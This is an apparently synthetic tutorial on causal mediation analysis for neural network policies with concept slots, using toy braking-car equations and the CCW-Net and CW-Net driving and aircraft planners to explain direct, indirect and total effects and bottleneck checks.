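# Causal mediation analysis of learned concepts in neural network policies: direct, indirect and total effects

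## Total, direct and indirect effects in a policy with internal concepts

Causal mediation analysis is a family of methods for dividing the effect of a cause on an outcome into the part that passes through an intermediate variable and the part that does not. These methods come from psychology, epidemiology and economics. In a standard example, a drug gives some patients a headache, so they take aspirin, which also affects the disease. A doctor may want to know how much of the drug's benefit would remain without the aspirin. Here the drug is the treatment, the aspirin is the mediator and recovery is the outcome.

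Researchers now apply the same analysis to neural networks, which are programs built from layers of simple numerical units connected by weights learned in training. A policy is a function, here a neural network, that maps an input such as a camera image to an action such as braking. Some policies contain concept slots, which are parts of the network that the designers have each assigned to one human concept. Each slot holds a single number or a short vector. Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, built such a policy for a simulated aircraft that follows another aircraft. It outputs a pitch command and a roll command, and its four slots stand for lead pursuit, lag pursuit, climb and dive, which are terms pilots use. A concept is active for an input when the label marks it as present, and inactive when the label marks it as absent.

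A display of the active slots may not explain a policy's action. If an aircraft pitches up while "climb" is on, that slot may not have caused the movement. Rountree and colleagues describe a self-driving car whose "passenger pickup" concept comes on alongside an action without helping to produce it. Such a slot can agree with its label on every input and still not explain why the car acted, because the car would have done the same with the slot at any other value.

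### A car with one concept slot

An invented car is enough to show how the analysis works. Its input x is 1 when there is an obstacle on the road and 0 when the road is clear. The network has one concept slot, "obstacle", whose value is m. The output Y is braking force in arbitrary units. Two equations describe the whole policy:

- m = x
- Y = 2x + 3m + 4xm

The slot copies the input perfectly. The term 3m is the braking the slot produces by itself. The term 2x comes from a bypass, which is any path from input to action that avoids the concept slots. The term 4xm is an interaction, the extra braking that appears only when the obstacle registers both in the slot and on the bypass.

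Equations like these form a structural causal model. Each equation is the mechanism for exactly one variable and computes it from its direct causes, usually with a noise term for whatever the model leaves out. The equals sign works like assignment in a program, so changing m changes Y, but not the reverse. The car's graph has arrows from x to m, from m to Y, and directly from x to Y. For a neural network, we don't have to guess the graph. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) treats the network's computation graph as the causal graph, with every component a possible mediator between input and output.

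An intervention, as Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, define its basic form, replaces the mechanism of a variable with a constant and leaves all the other mechanisms as they were. The usual notation is do(m = 1). Applied to the car on a clear road, do(m = 1) cuts the arrow from x to m. The input stays at 0, the slot goes to 1, and the car brakes with force 3. Normal driving never produces that combination, but the equations give an answer for it all the same. Writing Y(x, m) for the braking force with both values set by hand, there are four possibilities:

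| | Slot at 0 | Slot at 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clear road (x = 0) | 0 | 3 |
| Obstacle (x = 1) | 2 | 9 |

Normal driving visits only two of these cells, the 0 and the 9, so driving logs are not enough to determine what the slot does. Suppose a second car has the equation Y = 9x and a third has Y = 9m, both with m = x as before. All three cars brake identically on every input, and all three show "obstacle" whenever they brake. The slot is perfectly accurate in each car, so its accuracy cannot distinguish them either. Setting the slot to 0 in front of an obstacle reduces the first car's braking from 9 to 2 and the third car's to 0. The second car still brakes at 9 because its slot is correlated with braking but does not affect it.

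### The four basic effects

Let M(x) be the value that the slot takes of its own accord when the input is x. In the car, M(0) = 0 and M(1) = 1. The treatment is the change of input from 0 to 1, from clear road to obstacle. For a single case the four effects are:

- Total effect: TE = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)) = 9 − 0 = 9
- Controlled direct effect: CDE(m) = Y(1, m) − Y(0, m) = 2 + 4m
- Natural direct effect: NDE = Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0)) = 2 − 0 = 2
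- Natural indirect effect: NIE = Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)) = 3 − 0 = 3

With many cases, one takes the average of each difference over all of them.

The total effect of changing the input includes the response of everything downstream. The controlled direct effect is the effect of changing the input while the slot is held at a chosen value m, the same for every case. It is 2 when m is 0 and 6 when m is 1, so a controlled direct effect is incomplete unless m is reported with it. The natural direct effect is also the effect of changing the input with the slot held fixed, but each case keeps the slot value it had before the change. The natural indirect effect is the effect of keeping the input fixed and changing only the slot, to the value it would have had if the input had changed.

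There is no controlled indirect effect. Holding a mediator constant blocks the path through it, but the direct arrow from x to Y has no variable on it that one could hold constant to block the direct path.

Mediation analysis before these definitions, going back to path analysis in the 1920s, mostly assumed linear equations. If m = αx and Y = βx + γm, the direct effect is β, the indirect effect is the product αγ, and the total is β + αγ. These formulas don't define the effects when the equations are not linear. In *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, Robins and Greenland (1992) showed that the most common method of separating the two effects in epidemiology, statistical adjustment for the intermediate variable, can give a biased direct effect. They also showed that randomizing the exposure does not separate the effects without special assumptions, even in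 a crossover trial, where each person receives both exposures in turn.

In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, Pearl (2001) expressed the natural effects in structural equations, without assuming linearity, and derived conditions under which they can be identified from data. One of his examples is a dispute over sex discrimination in hiring, with male applicants as the baseline. The natural direct effect, which concerns employers' prejudice, is the change in men's hiring rate if employers treated their applications as women's but their qualifications stayed the same. The natural indirect effect, which concerns education, is the change if men had women's qualifications but employers still treated them as men. In a policy, the direct effect passes through the bypass and the indirect effect through the concept slot.

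Pearl also describes a patient who takes aspirin only if treated with a drug that works only when aspirin is present. Without treatment the patient takes no aspirin, and without aspirin the drug does nothing, so the natural direct effect is zero, but the controlled direct effect with aspirin present is not. The analogous car has the equation Y = 4xm. Its natural direct and indirect effects are both 0, yet it brakes at 4 whenever there is an obstacle.

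### Why 2 and 7 make the total, and 2 and 3 do not

In the original car, the natural direct effect of 2 and the natural indirect effect of 3 add up to 5, but the total effect is 9. The remaining 4 comes from the interaction term. Both natural effects start from a clear road with the slot at 0 and change only the obstacle or only the slot, so the product xm stays at zero. It is nonzero only when the obstacle is present and the slot is on, and neither natural effect includes that case.

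Raising the braking force from 0 to 9 requires changing both the input and the slot. If the input changes first, the force rises from 0 to 2, and changing the slot then adds 7. If the slot changes first, the force rises from 0 to 3, and changing the input then adds 6.

Chetty and Imai (2025), in *Uncovering Causal Mechanisms*, a lecture on methods for economists, handle this by giving each natural effect an index t for the treatment value at which the other path stays:

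- NDE(t) = Y(1, M(t)) − Y(0, M(t)), so NDE(0) = 2 and NDE(1) = 6
- NIE(t) = Y(t, M(1)) − Y(t, M(0)), so NIE(0) = 3 and NIE(1) = 7

The decomposition that always holds is TE = NDE(1 − t) + NIE(t). One effect has to use index 0 and the other index 1. The proof for t = 1 takes one line, because the middle terms cancel:

[Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))] + [Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))] = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)).

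Pearl proved the same thing in 2001, writing the total effect as the natural direct effect minus the natural indirect effect of the reverse transition. For the car, the reverse transition starts with the obstacle present and the slot on. Keeping the obstacle and moving the slot back to its clear-road value changes the braking from 9 to 2, so this indirect effect is −7. The natural direct effect is 2, so the total effect is 2 − (−7) = 9.

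Chetty and Imai also give formulas for a linear model with an interaction. If m = a + bx and Y = βx + γm + δxm, then NDE(t) = β + δ(a + tb) and NIE(t) = b(γ + tδ). The gap between the two versions of the indirect effect is therefore bδ, which is zero if there is no interaction (δ = 0) or if the treatment does not change the mediator (b = 0). In the car example, b = 1 and δ = 4.

Both 3 and 7 are legitimate answers to "how much goes through the slot?" Pearl (2014), in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation*, describes the natural indirect effect (3 for the car) as the part of the response that mediation is sufficient to explain, and TE − NDE (7 for the car) as the part that is owed to mediation. An engineer who fears that the slot may get stuck at 0 needs the 7, since braking in front of an obstacle would then fall from 9 to 2. An engineer who fears a false "obstacle" reading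 on a clear road needs the 3.

The total effect minus the direct effect can also differ greatly from the indirect effect in realistic data. In a hypothetical example from Pearl, a training programme raises students' pass rate by 46 percentage points, partly by getting them to do more homework. The natural direct effect is 32 points. The remaining 14 points, about 30% of the total, would disappear if the programme stopped encouraging homework. But the extra homework without the programme would raise the pass rate by only 3.5 points, the natural indirect effect, which is under 8% of the total. Either percentage alone would mislead a reader about the role of homework.

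Papers on neural networks do not agree on which version to use. Rountree and colleagues take the direct effect with the slots at their old values and the indirect effect under the new treatment, which for a single slot adds up properly. Geiger and colleagues measure both effects backwards from the output under the new input. Applied to the toy car, the definitions give:

| Definition | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Sum |
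| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pearl, 2001 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Rountree and colleagues | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| Geiger and colleagues | 6 | 7 | 13 |

The first pair omits the interaction, and the last pair includes it twice. Mueller and colleagues add another variant, in which the indirect effect is the output of a normal run minus the output after the intervention. Overwriting the slot with 0 in front of an obstacle then gives 9 − 2 = 7, while overwriting it with 1 on a clear road gives 0 − 3 = −3. Even the sign of a published indirect effect therefore depends on the convention, so anyone who reports one should state the input value during the intervention and the order of subtraction. With several slots, interactions between them also require a separate term.

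### What a network allows that a patient does not

The nested counterfactual Y(1, M(0)) is the braking force when an obstacle is present but the slot has the value it would have had without the obstacle. The corresponding quantity for a patient cannot be observed, because a doctor who gives the drug can no longer see how much aspirin the patient would have taken without it. Pearl notes that testing the same people under both conditions is rarely feasible.

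Randomizing the mediator as well as the treatment does not determine the natural effects. Chetty and Imai consider an experiment that randomizes only the treatment in one group and both the treatment and the mediator in the other. This design determines the controlled direct effect, but the range of natural effects compatible with the data always includes zero. To estimate natural effects from such data, researchers have to assume *cross-world independence*: the outcome a person would have under one treatment, with the mediator at a given level, is statistically independent of the mediator value the same person would have under the other treatment. This assumption cannot be tested because no one can be observed under both treatments at once.

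One experimental design does work. Researchers assign a person a treatment and observe the mediator. Then they switch the same person to the opposite treatment, hold the mediator at the observed value, and observe the outcome. Chetty and Imai point out that this requires the first round not to influence the second. It also requires a way to hold the mediator fixed, which the crossover trials that Robins and Greenland discussed lack because those trials vary only the exposure.

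For a neural network this design is easy. One can store the value of a slot, overwrite it in a later run, and reset everything in between. Four runs are enough for the car:

1. Run the policy on the clear road and store the slot value M(0) and the action. The braking force is 0.
2. Run it on the obstacle and store M(1) and the action. The braking force is 9.
3. Run it on the obstacle again, but write M(0) into the slot before the rest of the network computes the action. The braking force is 2.
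4. Run it on the clear road again, with M(1) written into the slot. The braking force is 3.

Every effect calculated in the previous pages is a difference between two of these four numbers. If the policy has a memory, the analyst restores that memory to the same state before each run, and if the policy draws random numbers, the analyst reuses the same ones. Geiger and colleagues stress that researchers can measure and change a network's internal variables with perfect precision, which they cannot do for the weather, brains or economies.

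Measuring the effect for each case separately also avoids an error in older methods, which commonly multiply the average effect of the treatment on the mediator by the average effect of the mediator on the outcome. Chetty and Imai warn that when effects vary between cases, both averages can be positive while the average indirect effect is negative. Suppose that on half of the inputs the treatment raises the mediator by 3 and each unit of the mediator lowers the outcome by 1. On the other half, the treatment lowers the mediator by 1 and each unit raises the outcome by 3. Both averages are +1, so multiplying them gives an indirect effect of +1, but the actual indirect effect is −3 on every input. A researcher studying people might never discover this, whereas one studying a network can see it by looking at the cases one by one.

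The four runs give the exact effect of the slot on the braking command, but they don't measure whether the car stops in time. Rountree and colleagues likewise restrict their causal claims to what happens between the concept slots and the network's output.

### How the method came to neural networks

In the late 2010s, researchers usually used probing classifiers to find out what a language model represents. A probing classifier is a small separate model trained to read some property, such as the grammatical number of a word, from the network's internal values. If the probe succeeds, the information is there, but the network may not use it. Judging the car's slot by its accuracy has the same weakness. According to the history by Mueller and colleagues, researchers began to change internal values directly in 2017 and 2018, for example by forcing single neurons on or off in image generators,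 and the approach became popular in 2020.

A study of gender bias made causal mediation analysis of neural networks popular. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied Pearl's natural effects with neurons and attention heads (the components that move information between words) as the mediators. In one example, the input is "The nurse said that", and the outcome is the probability of "he" as the next word divided by the probability of "she". For GPT-2, a language model from 2019, the two probabilities were about 3.1% and 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. The treatment replaces "nurse" with "man", which raises the ratio to about 13.1. They measured effects as proportional changes, so the total effect is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or roughly 93. (This would not work for the toy car, because its braking force at the starting point is zero.) For the indirect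 effect, they kept "nurse" in the sentence and gave a neuron the value it takes for "man". For the direct effect, they changed "nurse" to "man" and held the neuron at its value for "nurse".

Vig and colleagues also saw that networks avoid the difficulty that had held up the work on patients, because they could produce the output for the same sentence under any intervention. On a related set of sentences, they found that changing 10 of the 144 attention heads in the small version of GPT-2 matched the effect of changing all of them.

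For attention heads, the direct and indirect effects added up to approximately the total, which surprised the researchers because the model is so non-linear. They explained that the effects sum to the total if moving the mediator changes the outcome by the same amount under the old input as under the new one. This condition fails in the car example, where those amounts are 3 and 7. Their model happened to nearly meet it, but that is no reason to expect a policy to do so.

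Concept slots are named from the start, so the analysis needs to test whether they affect the policy's action, rather than search for the components that matter, as it does with unnamed neurons and attention heads. Rountree and colleagues tested an earlier design, the Concept Wrapper Network, on the aircraft task. Its slots identified the right concept 91.2% of the time for lead or lag pursuit and 98.2% of the time for climb or dive. Yet the active concepts carried only 50.0% (± 6.2 points) of the effect on the action. Two of the four concepts are active at any moment, so spreading the effect over the slots regardless of their labels would also give 50%.

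## When the direct effect is zero by construction

The toy car braked with force Y = 2x + 3m + 4xm, where the obstacle x affects the force without going through the slot m in the terms 2x and 4xm. A designer can remove both terms by making the last stage of the network read only the concept slots. The braking force is then a function of m alone, such as Y = 9m, and the direct effect is zero by construction. A layer of slots that every path from input to action must cross is called a bottleneck. Whether a policy has one depends on its wiring, so an analyst can check by reading the code.

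### Checking the paths

The check has four steps:

1. Decide what counts as the input and what counts as the action.
2. Draw the computation graph, with a node for every value and an arrow wherever one value enters the calculation of another. Include values that the policy keeps from earlier time steps and everything that alters the action after it leaves the network.
3. Delete the concept slots and their arrows.
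4. Follow the remaining arrows forward from the input. Any route that still reaches the action is a bypass. If there is none, every path crosses the concept layer.

Deleting the slots checks all the paths at once, which matters because a network can have many. A skip connection copies a value past one or more layers and feeds it back in later. A network of 20 blocks, each with a skip connection around it, has 2²⁰ paths, or more than a million.

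Step 2 requires more than a published diagram. *TreeIRL* (Tomov, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner from the self-driving company Motional, and its architecture diagram omits the skip connections, as a note under it states. In the paper's equations, one of these connections lets the component that prepares a possible trajectory for scoring read the raw description of the scene as well as an encoded version of it. Concept slots placed only on the encoded version could look like a bottleneck in the diagram even though the raw description bypasses them.

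The analyst can also test the result by storing all the slot values for one input, then running the policy on a different input with the stored values written in. If the slots form a bottleneck, the action must match the first input's action, up to rounding. A single larger mismatch proves that there is a bypass. Agreement on thousands of pairs is weaker evidence that there is none, because a bypass may be active only on rare inputs, such as those that trigger an emergency rule.

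### Why the effects vanish

Suppose the check finds no bypass, so that Y(x, m) = h(m), where m stands for the values of all the slots together. For any two inputs, here written 0 and 1, the definitions give:

- CDE(m) = h(m) − h(m) = 0, for every m
- NDE(t) = h(M(t)) − h(M(t)) = 0, for t = 0 and t = 1
- NIE(t) = h(M(1)) − h(M(0)), for t = 0 and t = 1
- TE = h(M(1)) − h(M(0))

Both versions of the indirect effect therefore equal the total effect, whereas the original car had indirect effects of 3 and 7, depending on the input during the intervention. The proof holds for each case, not just on average, however non-linear h is.

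The interaction between input and concepts disappears too. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* (Gao, Li and Luo, 2022) reviews the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele's division of the total effect into four parts, which are defined relative to a fixed reference value m* of the mediator. The table shows this division for the original car, with m* = 0, and for any policy with a bottleneck.

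| Component | Formula | Original car | Y = h(m) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Controlled direct effect | Y(1, m*) − Y(0, m*) | 2 | 0 |
| Reference interaction | Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0)) − Y(1, m*) + Y(0, m*) | 0 | 0 |
| Mediated interaction | Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)) + Y(0, M(0)) | 4 | 0 |
| Pure indirect effect | Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)) | 3 | h(M(1)) − h(M(0)) |

The word "pure" comes from Robins and Greenland. Pearl adopted their pure direct effect and renamed it "natural", according to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015).

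The converse also holds for the controlled direct effect. Under Pearl's definition, the input has such an effect if the action differs between some two inputs at some setting of the other variables. If the action never differs in this way, Y depends on m alone. A natural direct effect of zero is weaker evidence, since the car with Y = 4xm has a bypass, yet its natural direct effect was zero. An average direct effect can also be zero despite a bypass, for instance if the bypass adds 2 to the braking on half of the inputs and subtracts 2 on the other half. Anyone who reports a direct effect of zero should therefore state whether it follows from the wiring or was measured.

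A zero direct effect also requires holding all the slots at once. Suppose a car has two slots that both copy the obstacle, and let its braking be Y = 3m₁ + 6m₂. If the analyst holds only m₁ at 0, the obstacle still raises the braking by 6, through m₂. That 6 is a direct effect if m₁ is the only mediator, but part of the indirect effect if both slots are treated as mediators. The policy can still have interactions between slots, such as a term m₁m₂, because they are part of h.

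### CCW-Net: from input to slots to action

Rountree and colleagues' aircraft policy, the Causal Concept Wrapper Network (CCW-Net), is wired as a single chain, X → Z → M → Ŷ.

The first arrow is a backbone, a trained policy whose weights are fixed. Z is the set of values in its last hidden layer. A small three-layer network, the concept encoder, turns Z into one vector M_j per concept. In the aircraft task, each vector has 16 numbers, so the four vectors contain 64 in total.

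The encoder then rescales each vector v with a "squash" function, which keeps the direction and changes the length from ‖v‖ to ‖v‖²/(1 + ‖v‖²). A vector of length 3 shrinks to 0.9, and one of length 0.1 shrinks to about 0.01. Training pushes the length towards 1 when the concept is active and towards 0 when it is inactive. This leaves the direction free to encode how the concept applies in the current situation, which might include how steep a climb is.

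The last arrow is an attention head, which computes a weighted sum of the slots for each output r (pitch or roll, for the aircraft):

- Match between output r and slot j: s_rj = (W_Q q_r) · (W_K M_j) / √D
- Weight of slot j: α_rj = exp(s_rj) / Σ_l exp(s_rl)
- Weighted sum: c_r = Σ_j α_rj W_O W_V M_j
- Action: Ŷ_r = tanh(w_r · c_r + b_r)

D is the number of entries in each slot. The matrices W, the vectors q_r and w_r and the number b_r are constant after training, so only the slots M_j vary with the input in these lines. The query q_r is especially important in a path check because many attention layers compute their queries from the input. If this head computed q_r from Z, the scene could change the weights on the slots without changing the slots, and the direct effect would not be zero by construction. With CCW-Net's fixed queries, setting every slot to zero gives the output tanh(b_r) whatever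 the aircraft is facing.

The zero direct effect applies to Ŷ, the output of the wrapper's new head. The backbone originally had its own final layers for turning Z into an action. If an operator lets those layers control the aircraft and uses the slots only as a display, no slot affects the flight, and the direct effect equals the total effect.

### No common cause of slots and action

Studies of people can also suffer from mediator–outcome confounding, where something else influences both the mediator and the outcome. For example, frail patients may take more aspirin and also recover more slowly, so comparing patients who took aspirin with those who did not mixes the effect of aspirin with the effect of frailty. Randomizing the drug does not solve this, because patients still decide how much aspirin to take.

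*Ignorability* excludes it. For CCW-Net, this condition is Ŷ(m) ⊥ M | X, where Ŷ(m) is the action the policy would produce with its slots set to m, and M is the values the slots take without intervention. Among cases with the same input X, Ŷ(m) must be statistically independent of M. A policy without randomness meets the condition trivially, because X then determines M.

Rountree and colleagues prove that it also holds for policies with random parts. These include policies that draw their actions at random and networks with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units. They give each stage its own noise:

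Z = f(X, U_f), M = g(Z, U_g), Ŷ = h(M, U_h)

Their main condition is that the head's noise U_h is independent of everything upstream, meaning X, U_f and U_g jointly. With the slots set to m, the action Ŷ(m) = h(m, U_h) depends only on U_h, and the natural slot values M depend only on X, U_f and U_g. Ŷ(m) is therefore independent of X and M jointly, which implies that it is independent of M given X.

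An invented example shows how the condition can fail. Suppose a programmer reuses one random bit u, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, in both the encoder and the head. On a clear road, the slot is m = u and the braking is Y = 3m + 2u. In the driving logs, the car brakes at 5 when the slot is 1 and at 0 when it is 0, so the slot seems to add 5. If the analyst sets the slot by hand, the average braking is 4 with the slot at 1 and 1 with the slot at 0, so the slot's actual effect is 3.

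Independence from U_f and U_g prevents this error, and independence from X keeps the direct effect at zero. If the noise depended on the input, ignorability would still hold because it is conditional on the input, but the direct effect would no longer be zero. For example, a head whose noise averages 1 on a wet road and 0 on a dry road brakes harder on the wet road even when every slot is unchanged, because the input affects braking through the noise, bypassing the slots.

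Rountree and colleagues generate slot values with a separate model during training, and a second condition is that the random numbers U_s behind those values are independent of U_h. Strictly, the argument requires U_h to be independent of X and U_s jointly, and being independent of each separately does not guarantee this. If X and U_s are independent fair coin flips and U_h records whether they match, U_h is independent of either flip alone, but the two together determine it. The difference is unlikely to matter in practice, because a head that draws fresh random numbers meets the stronger requirement.

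The proposition is most useful when an analyst estimates effects from recorded inputs and uses slot values from one case in another. It does not guarantee that suitable cases exist. Rountree and colleagues list that as a separate condition, overlap, which requires comparable inputs on both sides of each comparison. The proposition also does not rule out confounding in the training data, where a sharp turn by the lead aircraft may influence both the concept labels and the expert's action.

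### CW-Net: concepts that rank the options but do not propose them

The Concept Wrapper Network (CW-Net), the earlier design that Rountree and colleagues tested on the aircraft, was made for self-driving cars. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues published it in *Nature* in September 2026. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the researchers inserted a concept classifier into the middle of an existing planner and forced the planner's final part to use its concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". They trained it on 130 million labelled scenes and trained it to imitate the original planner's decisions. CW-Net represents each concept as a single number, whereas CCW-Net can use a vector.

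In *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, Tomov (2026), a senior author of the *Nature* paper, writes that the final decision-making system acts only on the concepts, so if the car brakes, a concept triggered it. The first claim can be true even if the second is false, and which of them holds depends on where one draws the boundary of the system.

CW-Net's planner is a modified version of DriveIRL, which Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues (2022), in *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced. DriveIRL proposes a varied set of trajectories, removes some with a safety filter, and scores the rest with a model trained on more than 500 hours of expert driving. The car then follows the trajectory with the best score. Tomov and colleagues write this kind of planner as two equations:

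- Candidates: {τ₁, …, τ_k} ~ G(c, D(c, B(c)))
- Choice: the τ among these candidates with the highest score S(E(c, B(c), τ))

Here c is the description of the scene, including the map, the route and the other road users. B encodes the scene, D predicts what the other road users will do, and G generates the candidates. E combines the scene with one candidate, and S converts the result into a score.

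MIT News' description fits a concept layer between E and S. All scene information would then reach the scorer through the concepts, so the direct effect of the scene on a given candidate's score would be zero. But the generator G also takes the scene as input, and the path from c through G to the chosen trajectory contains no concepts. The concepts therefore fully mediate only the ranking of the candidates. This conclusion is inferred from the published equations, not measured.

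A small example shows how much of the effect can pass through the generator. Suppose the generator produces braking forces of 0 and 2 on a clear road, and 5 and 9 when there is an obstacle. The scorer reads only the "obstacle" slot. It scores the gentler option higher when the slot is 0 and the harder one higher when the slot is 1.

| | Slot at 0 | Slot at 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clear road offers 0 or 2 | 0 | 2 |
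| Obstacle offers 5 or 9 | 5 | 9 |

The scorer has no bypass, but the natural direct effect of the obstacle on braking is still 5, out of a total effect of 9, because the obstacle changes the options.

Real generators restrict the scorer in this way. Tomov and colleagues found that most candidates in DriveIRL accelerated or decelerated too much for the situation. Sometimes every candidate was inappropriate, and the safety filter might then remove them all. No concept value can select a good trajectory from such a set. Their planner, TreeIRL, keeps the rest of DriveIRL's architecture but replaces the generator with a search over possible action sequences.

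### A stop that no concept caused

The boundary mattered in practice when the researchers drove a Motional robotaxi with CW-Net and a safety driver on board. MIT News describes road tests on a private track, while Tomov mentions both a private test track and public roads around Las Vegas.

In one test the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. The researchers intervened on the input by removing the cone, and the car still stopped, which showed that the cone had no effect on the stop. CW-Net's display indicated a stopped vehicle ahead, although there was none. That indication was a better explanation than the cone, and the proof above gives some reason to trust it as far as the scoring goes. Confirming it would require lowering the "stopped vehicle" value by hand and checking whether the planner drives on, but neither account describes such a test.

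In another test the car consistently stopped for a cyclist, and the safety driver assumed that the planner had taken the cyclist into account. But the "close to cyclist" concept stayed below 1%. The planner had chosen a trajectory that would have caused a collision, and the car stopped because a rule-based backup system braked. MIT News writes that the model was not properly configured to detect the cyclist, whereas Tomov writes that the vehicle did detect the cyclist. Both can be true if other parts of the vehicle registered the cyclist and the experimental planner did not use that information.

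The display was right about the planner, and the safety driver became more cautious around the cyclist as a result. But this is also a case in which the car braked and no concept triggered it, so Tomov's claim holds for the scoring stage and fails for the vehicle. The same scene has different direct effects depending on what counts as the action:

| What counts as the action | Paths around the concepts | Direct effect of the scene |
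| --- | --- | --- |
| Score of a given candidate | None | Zero by construction |
| Trajectory that the planner chooses | Generator and any safety filter | Can be nonzero |
| Motion of the car | Also the backup system and the safety driver | Nonzero in the cyclist test |

Experimental planners often run inside a safety layer of this kind. Motional's engineers put CW-Net on the car with Lab2Car, a wrapper that Heim, Suárez-Ruiz and colleagues (2024) designed to make experimental planners safe enough for the road. Lab2Car takes the planner's trajectory as a rough sketch, derives limits on the car's position from the map and the detected road users, and computes a final trajectory that respects those limits. The map and the road users therefore influence the car's motion after the concepts have influenced the planner's trajectory. Neither MIT News nor Tomov identifies Lab2Car as the backup that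 stopped the car for the cyclist.

Heim and colleagues' experiments indicate how strong this path can be. They all used the same planner, Urban Driver, which imitates human driving. In 1,602 simulated scenarios, there were 0.057 front collisions per scenario when the wrapper followed the planner's sketch and ignored all obstacles. When the wrapper also had to stay behind other road users, the rate fell to 0.010, and the average distance travelled fell from 215 to 112 metres. On a private track, in a configuration that read the map but ignored other road users, the safety driver had to take over twice because the car failed to stop for a vehicle ahead. With the stay-behind rule switched on, the car stopped safely.

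Heim and colleagues recommend comparing the planner's sketch with the final trajectory to find unsafe behaviour that the wrapper conceals. The same log can be used for mediation analysis. If the two trajectories agree, the safety layer changed little in that case, and if they differ, the concepts cannot account for the difference.

### Other bypasses to look for

Safety layers and candidate generators are easy to miss because they lie outside the neural network. Several other bypasses are common enough to check for by name:

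- A skip connection from the backbone into the action head carries the scene around the slots, even if it supplies only a small correction.
- A gate or an attention query that the network computes from the input changes how the head uses the slots. It may have no effect while the slots are at zero, so the analyst should test it with active slots too.
- A selector that switches between planners affects the action by choosing which one drives. Heim and colleagues' public-road tests used one, alongside a second planner that followed lanes.
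- A final adjustment, such as a limit on braking that depends on the current speed, gives the input another way to affect the action.

In a policy with recurrent memory, which carries information from one time step to the next, the direct effect can depend on which input is treated. Suppose the current slot is m_t = x_t and the memory passes the previous input straight to the head, so the braking is Y_t = 3m_t + 2x_{t−1}. An analyst who changes only the current input and resets the memory before each run will correctly find that this treatment has a direct effect of zero. If the treatment is instead an obstacle in the previous frame that has since gone, the current slot is 0 but the car still brakes at 2, and the whole effect is direct because it bypasses the current slot.

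Memory can also be a common cause of the slots and the action if both the encoder and the head read it. Counting the memory as part of the input removes this confounding, because comparisons then hold the memory fixed, but it makes the arrow from memory to head a path that bypasses the slots. One solution is to let the head read only the current slots. Another is to store only earlier slot values in memory and count the slots at every time step as mediators, so that every path from an earlier image to the action passes through a slot.

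### What the wiring leaves open

A bottleneck guarantees that the slots together carry the whole effect, but not that any particular slot contributes to it. The policy Y = 9m₁ + 0m₂ has a direct effect of zero, yet its second slot has no influence on the action. Even Y = 5 passes the path check, because the direct, indirect and total effects of a constant action are all zero.

The proof also doesn't depend on the names of the slots, so it would still hold if someone swapped the labels "climb" and "dive" on the display. The encoder can also store information in a slot beyond what its label describes, a problem known as leakage, and the 64 numbers in the aircraft policy leave plenty of room for it. Even if the head uses that information, the direct effect is still zero because the information travels through a slot.

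Rountree and colleagues found an extreme case when they added a placebo concept to the aircraft policy. In one version trained without losses for causal alignment, the placebo slot carried 98.2% (± 2.9 points) of the effect on the action. This version still identified lead or lag pursuit correctly 95.7% of the time and climb or dive 99.4% of the time, and its direct effect was exactly zero.

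## Choosing the treatment, the outcome and the replacement values

A bottleneck makes the direct effect on the action zero for every pair of inputs, but the effect of a single slot depends on what the analyst changes, which result they measure and what they write into the slot. A figure such as the placebo slot's 98.2% is hard to interpret without knowing these three choices.

### Four possible treatments

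The most obvious treatment is to replace one input with another, as when the toy car's clear road becomes a road with an obstacle. Real inputs usually differ in many ways. If the clear road is sunny and the obstacle appears on a rainy night, the measured effect is that of changing the obstacle, the weather and the light together. Mueller and colleagues discuss pairs that differ in a single property, such as "The key" and "The keys" for a language model that has to choose between "is" and "are". Such pairs isolate the property, but someone has to construct them, and they only reveal the parts of the network that respond to that one contrast.

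When the input is a list of numbers, the analyst can change just one of them. Kancheti, Reddy and colleagues (2022), in *Matching Learned Causal Effects of Neural Networks with Domain Priors*, measure the effect of such a change relative to a baseline value of that number. In one of their examples, a network predicts body mass index from features such as how many dogs a person owns and how many miles they run each week. Changing the number of dogs while keeping the miles fixed gives a direct effect. If the miles also rise, as they might for a real dog owner, the result is the total effect. The mediator here is miles run, which is another input rather than a concept slot. In the aircraft policy, an analyst who moves the lead aircraft closer must likewise decide whether to change its speed as well.

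Rountree and colleagues use a different treatment when they train CCW-Net. They keep the input and flip the label of concept j from c_j to 1 − c_j. A generative model then supplies a slot value that suits the flipped label, and the head recomputes the action with only that slot changed. This shows whether the slot matters for that input. But the treatment enters the network at the slot, so its whole effect passes through the slot even if the network has a bypass, and a label flip can't show how much of a real obstacle's effect goes around the slot. In the toy car, Y = 2x + 3m + 4xm, flipping the label on a clear road changes the braking by 3, and would do so whatever the coefficient in the bypass term 2x.

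The third option is to change the concept in the scene. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the effect of a concept C on a model's output f as

CaCE = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)],

where I is an image and the averages run over images from some process that generates them. Suppose that cars and bicycles often appear together in the training photographs. A bicycle classifier then gives higher outputs on photographs with cars, even if editing the cars out would change nothing. The causal concept effect of "car" is zero in that case.

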